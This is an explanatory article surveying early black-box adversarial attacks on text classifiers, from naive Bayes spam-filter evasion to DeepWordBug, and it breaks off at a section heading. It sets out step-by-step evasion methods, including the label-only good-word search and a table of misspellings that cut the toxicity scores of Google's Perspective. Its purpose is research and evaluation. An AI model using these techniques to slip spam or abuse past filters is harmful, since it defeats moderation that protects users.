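# Black-box attacks on text classifiers: the early methods and how realistic they are

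## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, websites use them to flag abusive comments, and companies use them to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Some people have reason to want a wrong label, such as a spammer who wants an advertisement to be classified as legitimate mail.

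A black-box attack is one way to get that wrong label. Without knowing how the target classifier works inside, the attacker rewrites the text, often changing only a few letters or words, until the classifier makes a mistake. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces attacks on spam classifiers back to 2004. Work on attacking neural networks that process text came later and borrowed most of its ideas from research on images.

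### How a classifier turns text into a label

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the DeepWordBug attack, uses a one-line film review as an example: "this film has a special place in my heart". A neural network that labels such reviews first splits the text into units called tokens. In a word-level model each word is a token, so this review has nine.

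The model then looks up each token in its dictionary, a list of words that its builders fixed in advance, and replaces the token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The network combines the nine embeddings and outputs a confidence for each label. The confidences add up to 1, for example 0.96 for "positive" and 0.04 for "negative". The model predicts the label with the highest confidence.

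A dictionary of any fixed size will miss some words, because people keep adding names, technical terms and typing errors. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this growth with an empirical rule known as Heaps' law, under which a body of text with N words contains about kN^β distinct words, where k is a constant and β is often around one half. With β at one half, a collection a hundred times larger has roughly ten times as many distinct words.

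Word-level models replace every word outside their dictionary with a single placeholder, the unknown token. If someone types "herat" for "heart", the model receives the same embedding as it would for "zxqv". A human reader easily recognises the intended word, but the model loses the information it would have provided, and DeepWordBug exploits this difference.

Not every classifier has this problem. A character-level model treats each character as a token and can represent any word, but the film review becomes 41 tokens instead of nine, and a single letter carries much less meaning than a word. Most current language models use subword tokens as a compromise. As Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* explains, common words stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces, so "annoyingly" might become "annoying" and "ly". Some of these models build their tokens from the 256 possible values of a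 byte, so they can represent any string without an unknown token. A typo can still cause errors in such a model by turning a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, but the model no longer loses the whole word.

### Adversarial examples in images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for pictures. They started with a picture x, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l. They then looked for the smallest change r that would produce the wrong label:

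minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change (square each pixel's change, add them up, take the square root). The last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximation. For every network and picture they tried, the approximation found a misclassified picture that was hard to tell from the original.

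These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. In one test on handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right after researchers added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits. Carefully chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. In their best-known example ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit picture can record. They also offered an explanation of why such tiny changes work. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight moves the total by εn times the average size of the weights, which can be large because a picture has so many pixels.

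*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of the definition. An altered version x′ of an input x is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels x′, where D is some measure of distance. The definition assumes that a small distance doesn't change the true label. This is usually a safe assumption for images, because a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a change nobody can see. Research on images still uses the definition, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

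### Why the definition fails for text

Adding a small r to x can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it has no direct meaning for a word, because there is nothing halfway between "heart" and the next entry in the dictionary. An attacker also can't spread a change thinly over a hundred thousand inputs when the review has nine words.

One workaround is to add the small change to the embeddings, which are numbers, and then pick the dictionary word whose embedding is nearest to the result. Gao and colleagues objected that the new word may be irrelevant, because words with nearby embeddings don't always have related meanings. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested two attacks of this type on sentiment classifiers and found that the attacks tended to produce incoherent text.

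Another option is to replace the pixel norm with a distance made for text. The usual candidate is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Take "heart" and "herat", which differ by a swap of two neighbouring letters:

- Substitute "r" for "a": "heart" becomes "herrt".
- Substitute "a" for the second "r": "herrt" becomes "herat".

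That makes two operations. One wouldn't be enough, because a single substitution changes only one position and the words differ in two, while a single insertion or deletion changes the length. A swap therefore costs 2, whereas adding, dropping or replacing one letter costs 1. (Some versions of edit distance count a swap as one operation, so it matters which version a paper uses.)

Edit distance measures how similar two texts look, which is a poor guide to whether they deserve the same label. "I can now recommend this film" and "I can not recommend this film" are one substitution apart. Xu and colleagues' main objection to applying the image definition to text is that visual similarity doesn't imply the same label for sentences, as it does for pictures. They point out that without a separate requirement that the correct label stay the same, an attacker could trivially fool a sentiment classifier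 by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

The last difficulty, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, is that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Unless the change relies on invisible or look-alike characters, anyone who compares the two versions can find it. Researchers therefore needed another standard for an acceptable change. Some required the new text to look almost the same as the original, which leads to misspellings, and others required it to mean almost the same, which leads to synonyms. Morris and colleagues later sorted these standards into four kinds of constraint.

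### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much information they need. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label the film review negative, and tries changing "heart" to "herat", then "special" to "speical". Here is what the attacker would learn at each level of access, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Access | Original review | After "herat" | After "herat" and "speical" |
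|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Positive 0.96, plus the model's full workings | Positive 0.71, plus the model's full workings | Negative 0.56, plus the model's full workings |
| Score access | Positive 0.96 | Positive 0.71 | Negative 0.56 |
| Label-only access | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Query-free | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A white-box attacker has the model, including its dictionary and all its parameters. They can check that "herat" is missing from the dictionary and calculate which words matter most before changing any of them.

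With score access, the attacker submits texts and gets back the confidence for each label. If swapping one word lowers the confidence in the original label from 0.96 to 0.71, the attacker can tell that the swap helped, even though the label hasn't changed, and keeps it while looking for another. With label-only access, the attacker sees no sign of progress until the label flips, which makes the search much harder to guide.

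In a query-free attack, the attacker submits nothing to the target classifier beforehand. The attacker usually builds the altered text against a substitute model and hopes that the target makes the same mistake, which researchers call a transfer attack. Not all transfer attacks are query-free. NIST describes some in which the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers, and others in which the attacker never queries the target. The position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "no-box" for an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

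"Black-box" can refer to any of the last three levels, which causes much confusion. An attack that needs exact confidences is black-box because the attacker never sees the parameters, but it would fail against a service that returns only a label. Xu and colleagues consider the label-only case more realistic. The query budget, which is the number of texts the attacker may submit while building one adversarial text, also matters. In a laboratory, the researcher owns the classifier and can easily allow a budget of thousands.

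### Threat models

A threat model states these assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can do and must avoid. Carlini and colleagues list goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treat constraints on the attacker as part of capabilities. For text, it helps to list the constraints separately because much of the disagreement is about them.

For a spammer, a threat model might look like this:

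- **Goal:** the filter labels a spam message as legitimate. The opposite error is of no use.
- **Knowledge:** label-only access at best. The spammer can open an account with the same email service and see whether a test message reaches the inbox.
- **Capability:** the spammer can rewrite the message, but can't alter the filter or the data that trained it.
- **Constraints:** the recipient must still be able to read the message and understand the offer, and the spammer can't send so many tests that the service closes the account.

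Many experiments set a looser goal than this one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular label. When there are only two labels, such as positive and negative, the two goals are the same for any single text. The spammer's goal is still narrower, because the spammer only wants spam to be labelled as legitimate, not the reverse.

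Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence can't be properly tested without a threat model, because nobody can say which attacks would refute it. The same applies to claims about attacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering attacks on robots and other systems, notes that success rates obtained under different threat models aren't directly comparable.

### Two ways to count success

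Papers on text attacks mostly report one of two figures, which are easily confused. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of text attacks, describes a run of DeepWordBug on 200 film reviews. The classifier labelled 157 of them correctly before the attack, an accuracy of 78.5%. The software skipped the other 43 because the classifier had already mislabelled them. Of the 157 attacks, 128 succeeded and 29 failed.

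The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an allowed change that alters the label. Here it is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. After-attack accuracy is the classifier's accuracy once every input has been replaced by its attacked version. Here it is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. When the attack leaves already misclassified inputs alone, as in this run, the two are linked:

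after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

After-attack accuracy thus depends partly on the classifier's original accuracy. Had that been 60%, the same success rate would have left it at about 11%, and the attack would have looked more damaging without being more effective. After-attack accuracy and success rate also depend on the experimenter's constraints, because looser constraints permit more changes and so lead to more successes.

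### Same label, same meaning

An experimenter can set one of two requirements for the altered text. The weaker one is validity, which means that human readers still give the text its original label. The stricter one, meaning preservation, requires them to judge that it says the same thing as the original.

If an attacker changes the review to "this soundtrack has a special place in my heart", readers would still call it positive, so the change is valid. But the meaning has changed, because the review is now only about the music. The misspelled version, with "herat" for "heart", is valid and keeps the meaning as long as readers recognise the word.

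*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested validity by comparing the labels that people gave to altered texts with the original labels. To test meaning preservation, an experimenter has to show people both versions and ask whether the change kept the meaning. A change that keeps the meaning nearly always keeps the correct label too, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

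A valid change doesn't necessarily help the spammer. If an attack turns an advertisement for a watch into one for a clock, the change is valid because the message is still spam, but the message no longer advertises the watch.

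## Evading spam filters and the first neural text classifiers, 2004–2017

Spammers disguised their messages well before researchers began altering pictures to fool neural networks. They wrote "vi@gra" for "Viagra" and padded advertisements with ordinary words. The first research on attacking text classifiers was about how effective these tricks could be if spammers used them systematically.

### Spam filtering as a game

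In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains a fixed number of points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for each change. The best move is the set of changes that gets the message past the filter for the smallest loss, unless that loss exceeds the gain. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for a delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

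The filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam, and the messages came from a linguistics mailing list that had received 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of these before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, the filter missed 408. This was an early form of synonym substitution, although the experiment didn't test whether the altered messages still made sense.

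Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to counter the attack. For each message, it accounts for the spam messages that the spammer could have turned into this one and how likely those originals are. The new filter missed only 93 of the messages with added words and 164 of those with synonyms. But this test assumed that the filter's designer knew exactly how the spammer would choose the changes, and that the spammer knew everything about the original filter and believed nobody had adapted it. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that neither side would have such complete information in practice. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied what an attacker could learn by experimenting on the filter.

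### The good-word attack

Lowd and Meek applied this idea to a common spammers' trick in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also published in 2005. In a good-word attack, the spammer leaves the advertisement unchanged and adds words typical of legitimate mail.

The attack works because a naive Bayes filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. The following simplified example uses invented figures for a filter that has seen equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail and has a threshold of 1.5.

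| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 6% | 2% | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| watches | 4% | 1% | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| order | 6% | 3% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| meeting | 1% | 2% | ln 1/2 = −0.69 |
| attached | 1% | 3% | ln 1/3 = −1.10 |

A message with the first three words scores 3.18, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers the score to 1.39, and the message gets through. "Cheap" still adds 1.10, but the filter cannot detect that the new words are unrelated to the offer.

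Lowd and Meek trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and one using maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Like naive Bayes, maximum entropy sums word weights, but it sets them jointly to separate the two classes as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

A spammer who can't test messages has to guess which words will make them look legitimate. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Picking words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better.

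With label-only access the spammer can do better:

1. Start with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks.
2. Change the accepted message a word at a time towards the blocked one, until the filter blocks it. The spammer now has a message that is only just spam.
3. Add a single dictionary word to this message and submit it. If the filter accepts the result, the word is good.
4. Repeat with other words until the list is long enough.

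A slower version also ranks the good words by strength, by testing whether each can outweigh various spam-like words.

| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Strongest good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

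The top row favours the attacker because it shows only the better of two word lists for each filter. The 112-word result used a list made by comparing spam with Reuters news articles, and the 149-word result used one made by comparing spam with messages on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Against the other filter, the Reuters list would have needed 735 words and the Usenet list 257. Without any feedback, a spammer wouldn't know which list to use.

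The spammer can reuse one list for every message, so the high query counts aren't budgets for a single message, as query budgets usually are. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that proved effective. Before retraining, adding up to 100 words from the quicker search's list made naive Bayes block 63% less spam and maximum entropy block almost none. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. This defence assumes that the service can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which the experiment didn't test.

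### Gradients and the nearest word

In a neural network, a word's effect can depend on the words around it instead of being a fixed weight added to a total, so good words that work in one text may not work in another. The first attacks on neural text classifiers dealt with this by using the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each number in the input rose slightly. Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, so these were white-box attacks.

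In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. The network labelled film reviews as positive or negative and represented each word by an embedding of 128 numbers. For each number, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would reduce the network's confidence in the current label. The attack picks a word in the review and replaces it with the word from a 10,000-word dictionary whose embedding best matches those directions of change from the original. It repeats this until the label changes.

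Only the directions of the differences count, not their size, so the new word may be far from the old one even in the embedding space, although people often describe this as a search for the nearest word. In one negative review, which began "I wouldn't rent this one", the attack changed "I" to "Excellent". This made the network label the review positive but left the sentence ungrammatical. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), correctly says that the replacement words don't preserve meaning or grammar, but it also describes them as random, which isn't quite right because the gradient determines them.

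Papernot and colleagues' attack changed the network's label for all 2,000 reviews they tested, replacing about 9 words out of 71 on average. The network had trained on these reviews and had labelled all of them correctly. Its accuracy on new reviews was only 78%, and they gave no attack results for those. They left for future work how to make the altered reviews more grammatical and how to attack with less access to the network.

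### Phrases typical of a class

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (April 2017), Liang, Li and colleagues tried to make the changes harder for a reader to spot. They attacked a character-level network that sorted short encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes, such as companies, buildings and films. They used gradients to find the characters that mattered most in each training text. They then found the phrases with many such characters and picked the ones that came up most often in each class, such as "historic" for buildings.

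Inserting such a phrase is much like a good-word attack. The network labelled an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange a company with 99.7% confidence. With "historic" added before "principal stock exchange", it labelled the entry a building with 88.6% confidence. With "historic" added later in the entry instead, the label remained company, at 99.6% confidence. The word's position would not have mattered in a filter that sums word weights.

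Liang and colleagues also misspelled or removed phrases that supported the correct label. Changing "film" to "flim" in an entry about a film made the network label the entry a company, with 99.0% confidence. Misspellings can therefore work even on a model with no unknown token.

When one phrase wasn't enough to fool the classifier, the researchers put several in a new sentence, sometimes one that made a false claim. For example, they added to an entry on a light aircraft that the plane had appeared in an American action movie directed by Ron Howard. This changed the entry's meaning, but the change was still valid because the entry was still about an aircraft.

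All 26 altered texts they reported got the intended wrong label. They then gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered. The students chose the correct class for 94.8% of the altered texts and 94.2% of the originals, which is good evidence that the changes preserved the texts' correct classes. They also marked 240 places they thought someone had changed, but were right about only 12. However, the students had to find changes without seeing the originals, and nobody asked them whether the added claims were true, so invented sentences could still mislead readers who didn't notice them.

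This attack needed both the model and its training data. Finding the typical phrases took 116 hours of computing, and altering each text then took 10 to 20 minutes, including some human work. Liang and colleagues expected that an attacker could use a substitute model instead, but they didn't test this.

### Ranking words, then changing them

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated more of the process. They ranked the words of a text by how much each contributed to the predicted label, and worked down the list until the label changed. If a word was an adverb, the program deleted it. Otherwise it looked for a substitute that would help change the label, choosing from synonyms, typos that are real words (such as "god" for "good") and words specific to a film's genre. If the original was an adjective and the substitute an adverb, the program inserted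 the adverb in front of the adjective; otherwise it replaced the original word. Gao and colleagues later objected that this strategy is difficult to carry out automatically, though Samanta and Mehta did run it on two whole test sets.

Samanta and Mehta's attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 74.53% to 32.55%, but these figures understate its success. They also reported changing the label of 90.64% of the test reviews, so at most 9.36% kept their label, yet the classifier still got nearly a third right. Both results can be correct only if the program also attacked reviews that the classifier had already mislabelled, because with two labels, changing a wrong one makes it right. The figures imply that the attack succeeded on about 89% of the correctly classified reviews. Had it left the others alone, accuracy would have fallen to about 8%.

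Much of that success came from the genre words, which were typical of the original label within one genre but of the opposite label across all films. This made them especially likely to confuse a classifier that ignored genre. Without them, the success rate falls to about 40% by the same calculation. The substitutes could also change what a review said. In a positive review of a vampire film, "this one is a real winner" became "this one is a real whiner". An automatic similarity score averaged 0.92 between the original and altered reviews, but no human readers judged whether the meaning had changed.

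Samanta and Mehta first defined a word's contribution as the drop in the classifier's confidence when the word is deleted. This measure, which matters for later attacks, requires only score access. They decided that computing it would take too long for texts of several paragraphs and used the gradient instead, which made the attack white-box.

### Misspelling insults by hand

A much simpler test had already shown that a commercial classifier was vulnerable. In February 2017 Google and its offshoot Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is so that websites can flag abuse for moderators. Its demonstration page let anyone type a phrase and see the score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered by hand the offensive words in nine toxic phrases that Perspective's website offered as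 examples.

| Change | Toxicity before | Toxicity after |
|---|---|---|
| idiot → idiiot | 84% | 20% |
| stupid → st.upid | 86% | 2% |
| idiots, uneducated → i.diots, un.educated | 90% | 15% |
| idiots, nationalists, lies → idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 80% | 17% |
| stupid, ignorant → st.upid, ig.norant | 91% | 11% |
| stupid → stuipd | 89% | 17% |
| idiots → id.iots | 90% | 12% |
| moron → mo.ron | 80% | 13% |
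| Screw → S c r e w | 79% | 17% |

The average score fell from 85% to 14%. Adding "not" lowered the score far less. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, compared with 89% for the original insult. This suggests the model relied heavily on particular words. A misspelling that worked in one phrase also tended to work in others, so an abusive user could build a reusable list of misspellings, much as a spammer could with good words.

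These results show that the weakness existed, but not how common it was. Hosseini and colleagues didn't report how many alterations they tried and discarded, and they described Perspective as somewhat robust to random changes, so some misspellings probably failed. They also didn't ask people to read the altered phrases, although most readers would surely recognise "st.upid". The test didn't cover how a website would use the scores. A comment that scores 20% might still reach a moderator if the site sets a low threshold or if another user reports it.

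The scores come from an early version of Perspective. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that the service improved a great deal in its first three years, in response to criticism. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins noted a further model update in 2022 but still found serious shortcomings on their own set of test phrases. As of early December 2026, the service is still running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close after December 31, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February.

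### What was missing by the end of 2017

None of these attacks on neural classifiers was both automatic and able to work from the classifier's outputs alone. The three gradient-based attacks needed access to the model itself. Hosseini and colleagues needed only Perspective's scores, but they chose every misspelling by hand. Lowd and Meek's earlier search needed only labels, but it relied on the filter summing word weights. Automated attacks on commercial services came later, with TextBugger.

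Some work had considered attackers with limited knowledge. Hosseini and colleagues mention a 2016 method by Reddy and Knight that disguised a writer's gender without full access to the classifier. Its aim was different, however, because it could mislead human readers about the writer's gender too. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2018 that black-box attacks on text had received "little attention". There was still no practical program that could use only a neural classifier's confidence scores to find the words the classifier relied on and alter them automatically.

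## DeepWordBug, 2018: how it works and what it achieved

DeepWordBug, a program built by Gao and colleagues at the University of Virginia, works in two steps. It scores every word by how much the classifier's confidence depends on it, then misspells the words with the highest scores. The attacker needs access to the classifier's confidence scores, but not to its parameters, training data or dictionary.

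The researchers presented the attack at a security workshop in May 2018, with tests on two datasets. They then wrote a longer version of the paper with tests on eight datasets, and most of the results below come from it.

### Scoring the words

Take a text of n words, x₁ to xₙ, and let F be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the original text. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of scoring the word xᵢ:

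- **Replace-1** swaps the word for a string x′ that isn't in the dictionary and measures the drop in confidence: F(x₁ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, x′, xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ).
- **Temporal Head** cuts the text off just after the word, then just before it, and compares the two: F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).
- **Temporal Tail** does the same from the other end, with the text that starts at the word and the text that starts just after it: F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ).
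- **Combined** is Temporal Head + λ × Temporal Tail, where λ is a weight that the attacker chooses.

Suppose a classifier labels "it was not a boring film" positive, with a confidence of 0.80. The table shows the scores calculated from invented confidences, including 0.50 for an empty text.

| Word | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.00 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.00 | 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
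| was | 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01 | 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 | 0.79 − 0.78 = 0.01 | 0.03 |
| not | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.38 − 0.52 = −0.14 | 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68 | 0.54 |
| a | 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01 | 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02 | 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 | 0.03 |
| boring | 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 | 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.09 − 0.52 = −0.43 | −0.05 |
| film | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 | 0.04 |

In "it was not a boring film", the most important word is "not", because without it the sentence is a complaint. Temporal Head ranks "not" last because it uses only the text up to that word, "it was not", where "not" sounds negative and the classifier hasn't yet reached "boring", the word it reverses. Temporal Tail ranks "not" first, because the classifier's confidence is very different for "not a boring film" and "a boring film". Gao and colleagues added Temporal Tail because Temporal Head ignores everything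 that follows a word, and what follows often matters.

Each temporal column adds up to 0.30, the confidence for the whole sentence minus the confidence for an empty one, because the confidences in between cancel out. The two temporal rules divide this total among the words differently. Replace-1 scores need not add up to this total, but Replace-1 has the advantage of making the same kind of change that the attack will make later while leaving the rest of the text in place.

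### Misspelling the words

The program then edits the highest-scoring words. The attacker picks one of four types of edit, shown here on "boring":

- Swap two neighbouring letters: "boirng".
- Substitute a random letter for one of the letters: "borxng".
- Delete a letter: "borng".
- Insert a random letter: "borzing".

A word-level model turns all four kinds of misspelling into the same unknown token, so its input is identical whichever edit the attacker picks. In a test on news articles, Gao and colleagues found little difference between the four edits. Swaps did somewhat worse because each counts as two units of edit distance, so a limit of 30 allows 15 misspelled words instead of 30.

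An edit fails to produce the unknown token if it creates another dictionary word. The researchers considered this very unlikely, because there are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. That argument works well for long words but is weaker for short ones. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, and many small edits to a common short word produce another word. Deleting a letter from "not" can give "no", and substituting one can give "hot" or "now".

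In the example sentence, changing "not" to "nto" gives the classifier the same input as the Replace-1 test did. Its confidence in "positive" falls to 0.15 and the label flips. One of Gao and colleagues' real examples is a spam message about refinancing, which the spammer had already written as "ref inance". In the excerpt they print, the attack changes only "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands". The network's confidence that the message was spam fell from 1.00 to 0.14.

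Against a character-level model, DeepWordBug scores every character and replaces the ones it selects with spaces, so that "could" becomes "co ld". Such a model does not convert misspelled words to an unknown token, so the attack has to rely on missing letters disrupting the patterns the model has learned.

### How many queries it takes

Only the scoring step queries the target classifier. For a text of 40 words, the attacker submits the following:

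| Scoring rule | Texts submitted | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | The original and 40 versions with one word replaced | 41 |
| Temporal Head | 40 openings of the text and an empty text | 41 |
| Temporal Tail | 40 endings of the text and an empty text | 41 |
| Combined | 40 openings, 39 further endings and an empty text | 80 |

The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), which Qi of the DeepWordBug team co-wrote, also counts one query per word for this kind of ranking. If a service allowed only ten queries, the attacker could score only a quarter of the words in a 40-word text. Attacking a character-level model takes one query per character, or a few hundred for a short news article.

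In the workshop version, Gao and colleagues note that a recurrent network can calculate all the Temporal Head scores in a single pass because it reads the text from left to right. But only someone running the network can see its confidence after each word, so an attacker who can only submit texts has to submit each opening portion of the text separately.

After scoring the words, the program misspells them in ranked order until it has used up its edit budget. It never submits the altered text to the classifier, so it can't detect whether the label has already changed. This keeps the query count low, but the attacker needs one more query to find out whether the attack worked.

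The program often makes far more changes than it needs. QData, the research group that released the code, confirms that it alters every word when the budget exceeds the length of the text. In the example sentence, the misspelling "nto" was enough, but with a budget of 30 the program would misspell all six words. The classifier would then receive six unknown tokens, and its label would depend on how it treated them and might go back to "positive".

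### Later versions under the same name

Many later papers use DeepWordBug from a software library instead of the original code, and the algorithm in the library versions is different. The version in TextAttack tries all four edits on a word and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. It never edits a word twice and skips very common words such as "the". It works through the words in order of importance and, according to Yoo and colleagues' description of this type of search, stops as soon as the label flips. The altered texts therefore contain fewer misspellings, but each word it tries to alter can require up to four more queries.

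OpenAttack, another library, edits without checking the result, as the original attack does, but adds one query at the end to see whether the label changed. By default it alters only five words and uses look-alike characters instead of the four edits. Its code also mistakenly sorts the words in the wrong direction for the temporal and combined scores, so it alters the least influential words first. The default rule, Replace-1, doesn't have this problem. A result for "DeepWordBug" in a later paper may therefore describe an attack with a different query count and different misspellings from the one tested in 2018.

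### The experiments

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun assembled seven of the eight datasets for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). AG's News has news articles on four topics, DBPedia has encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, and Yahoo! Answers has questions in ten. The other four consist of Amazon and Yelp reviews, labelled either with a number of stars or as positive or negative. The eighth is the Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails.

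Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level model and a character-level model. The word-level model was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to carry information across long texts, and it read each text in both directions. The character-level model was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short stretches of characters. It had the same nine-layer design that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun had used.

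Both models were slightly less accurate than the best models of the time. On AG's News, the LSTM misclassified 9.5% of articles. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, Johnson and Zhang (2016) had reported an error of 6.6% for their own network and quoted 7.6% for the best of several much simpler linear models.

The edit budget was 30 for texts of any length. The researchers compared their scoring rules with two baselines that used the same misspellings but chose the words differently. One picked words at random. The other had white-box access and picked the words with the largest gradients, as Samanta and Mehta had done.

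The table gives the word-level model's accuracy, as a percentage, before and after each attack with letter substitutions. The last row averages the relative decreases, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as a decrease of 50%.

| Dataset | Average words | Original | Random | Gradient | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 41 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 48.5 | 36.1 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
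| Amazon, stars | 83 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 55.7 | 18.6 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Amazon, positive or negative | 83 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 42.6 | 36.2 |
| DBPedia | 54 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 25.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 85 | 73.4 | 65.7 | 50.0 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 26.5 | 23.5 |
| Yelp, stars | 131 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 53.2 | 23.4 | 36.6 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 130 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 88.4 | 37.8 | 70.2 | 34.5 | 46.2 |
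| Enron | 190 | 96.4 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 39.1 | 56.3 | 25.8 | 48.1 |
| Average decrease | | | 6.8% | 21.0% (corrected) | 63.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |

Temporal Tail did best on average, and Gao and colleagues report its 68% as their main result for this model. They could only know which rule was best after running all four. An attacker who had chosen Combined beforehand would have got 64%, only slightly less, but one who had chosen Temporal Head alone would have done clearly worse.

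These figures, like Samanta and Mehta's, probably understate how often the attack succeeded, because the program also alters texts that the classifier already misclassified. The relative decrease is therefore a lower bound on the attack success rate.

The attack was weaker on the character-level model, where the best rule lowered accuracy by an average of 48%. Replace-1 reduced this model's accuracy from about 90% to about 30% on AG's News, and from 95% to 46% on the positive and negative Amazon reviews. This is arguably more surprising than the LSTM result, because many people had expected character-level models to cope with misspellings.

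### AG's News and the size of the budget

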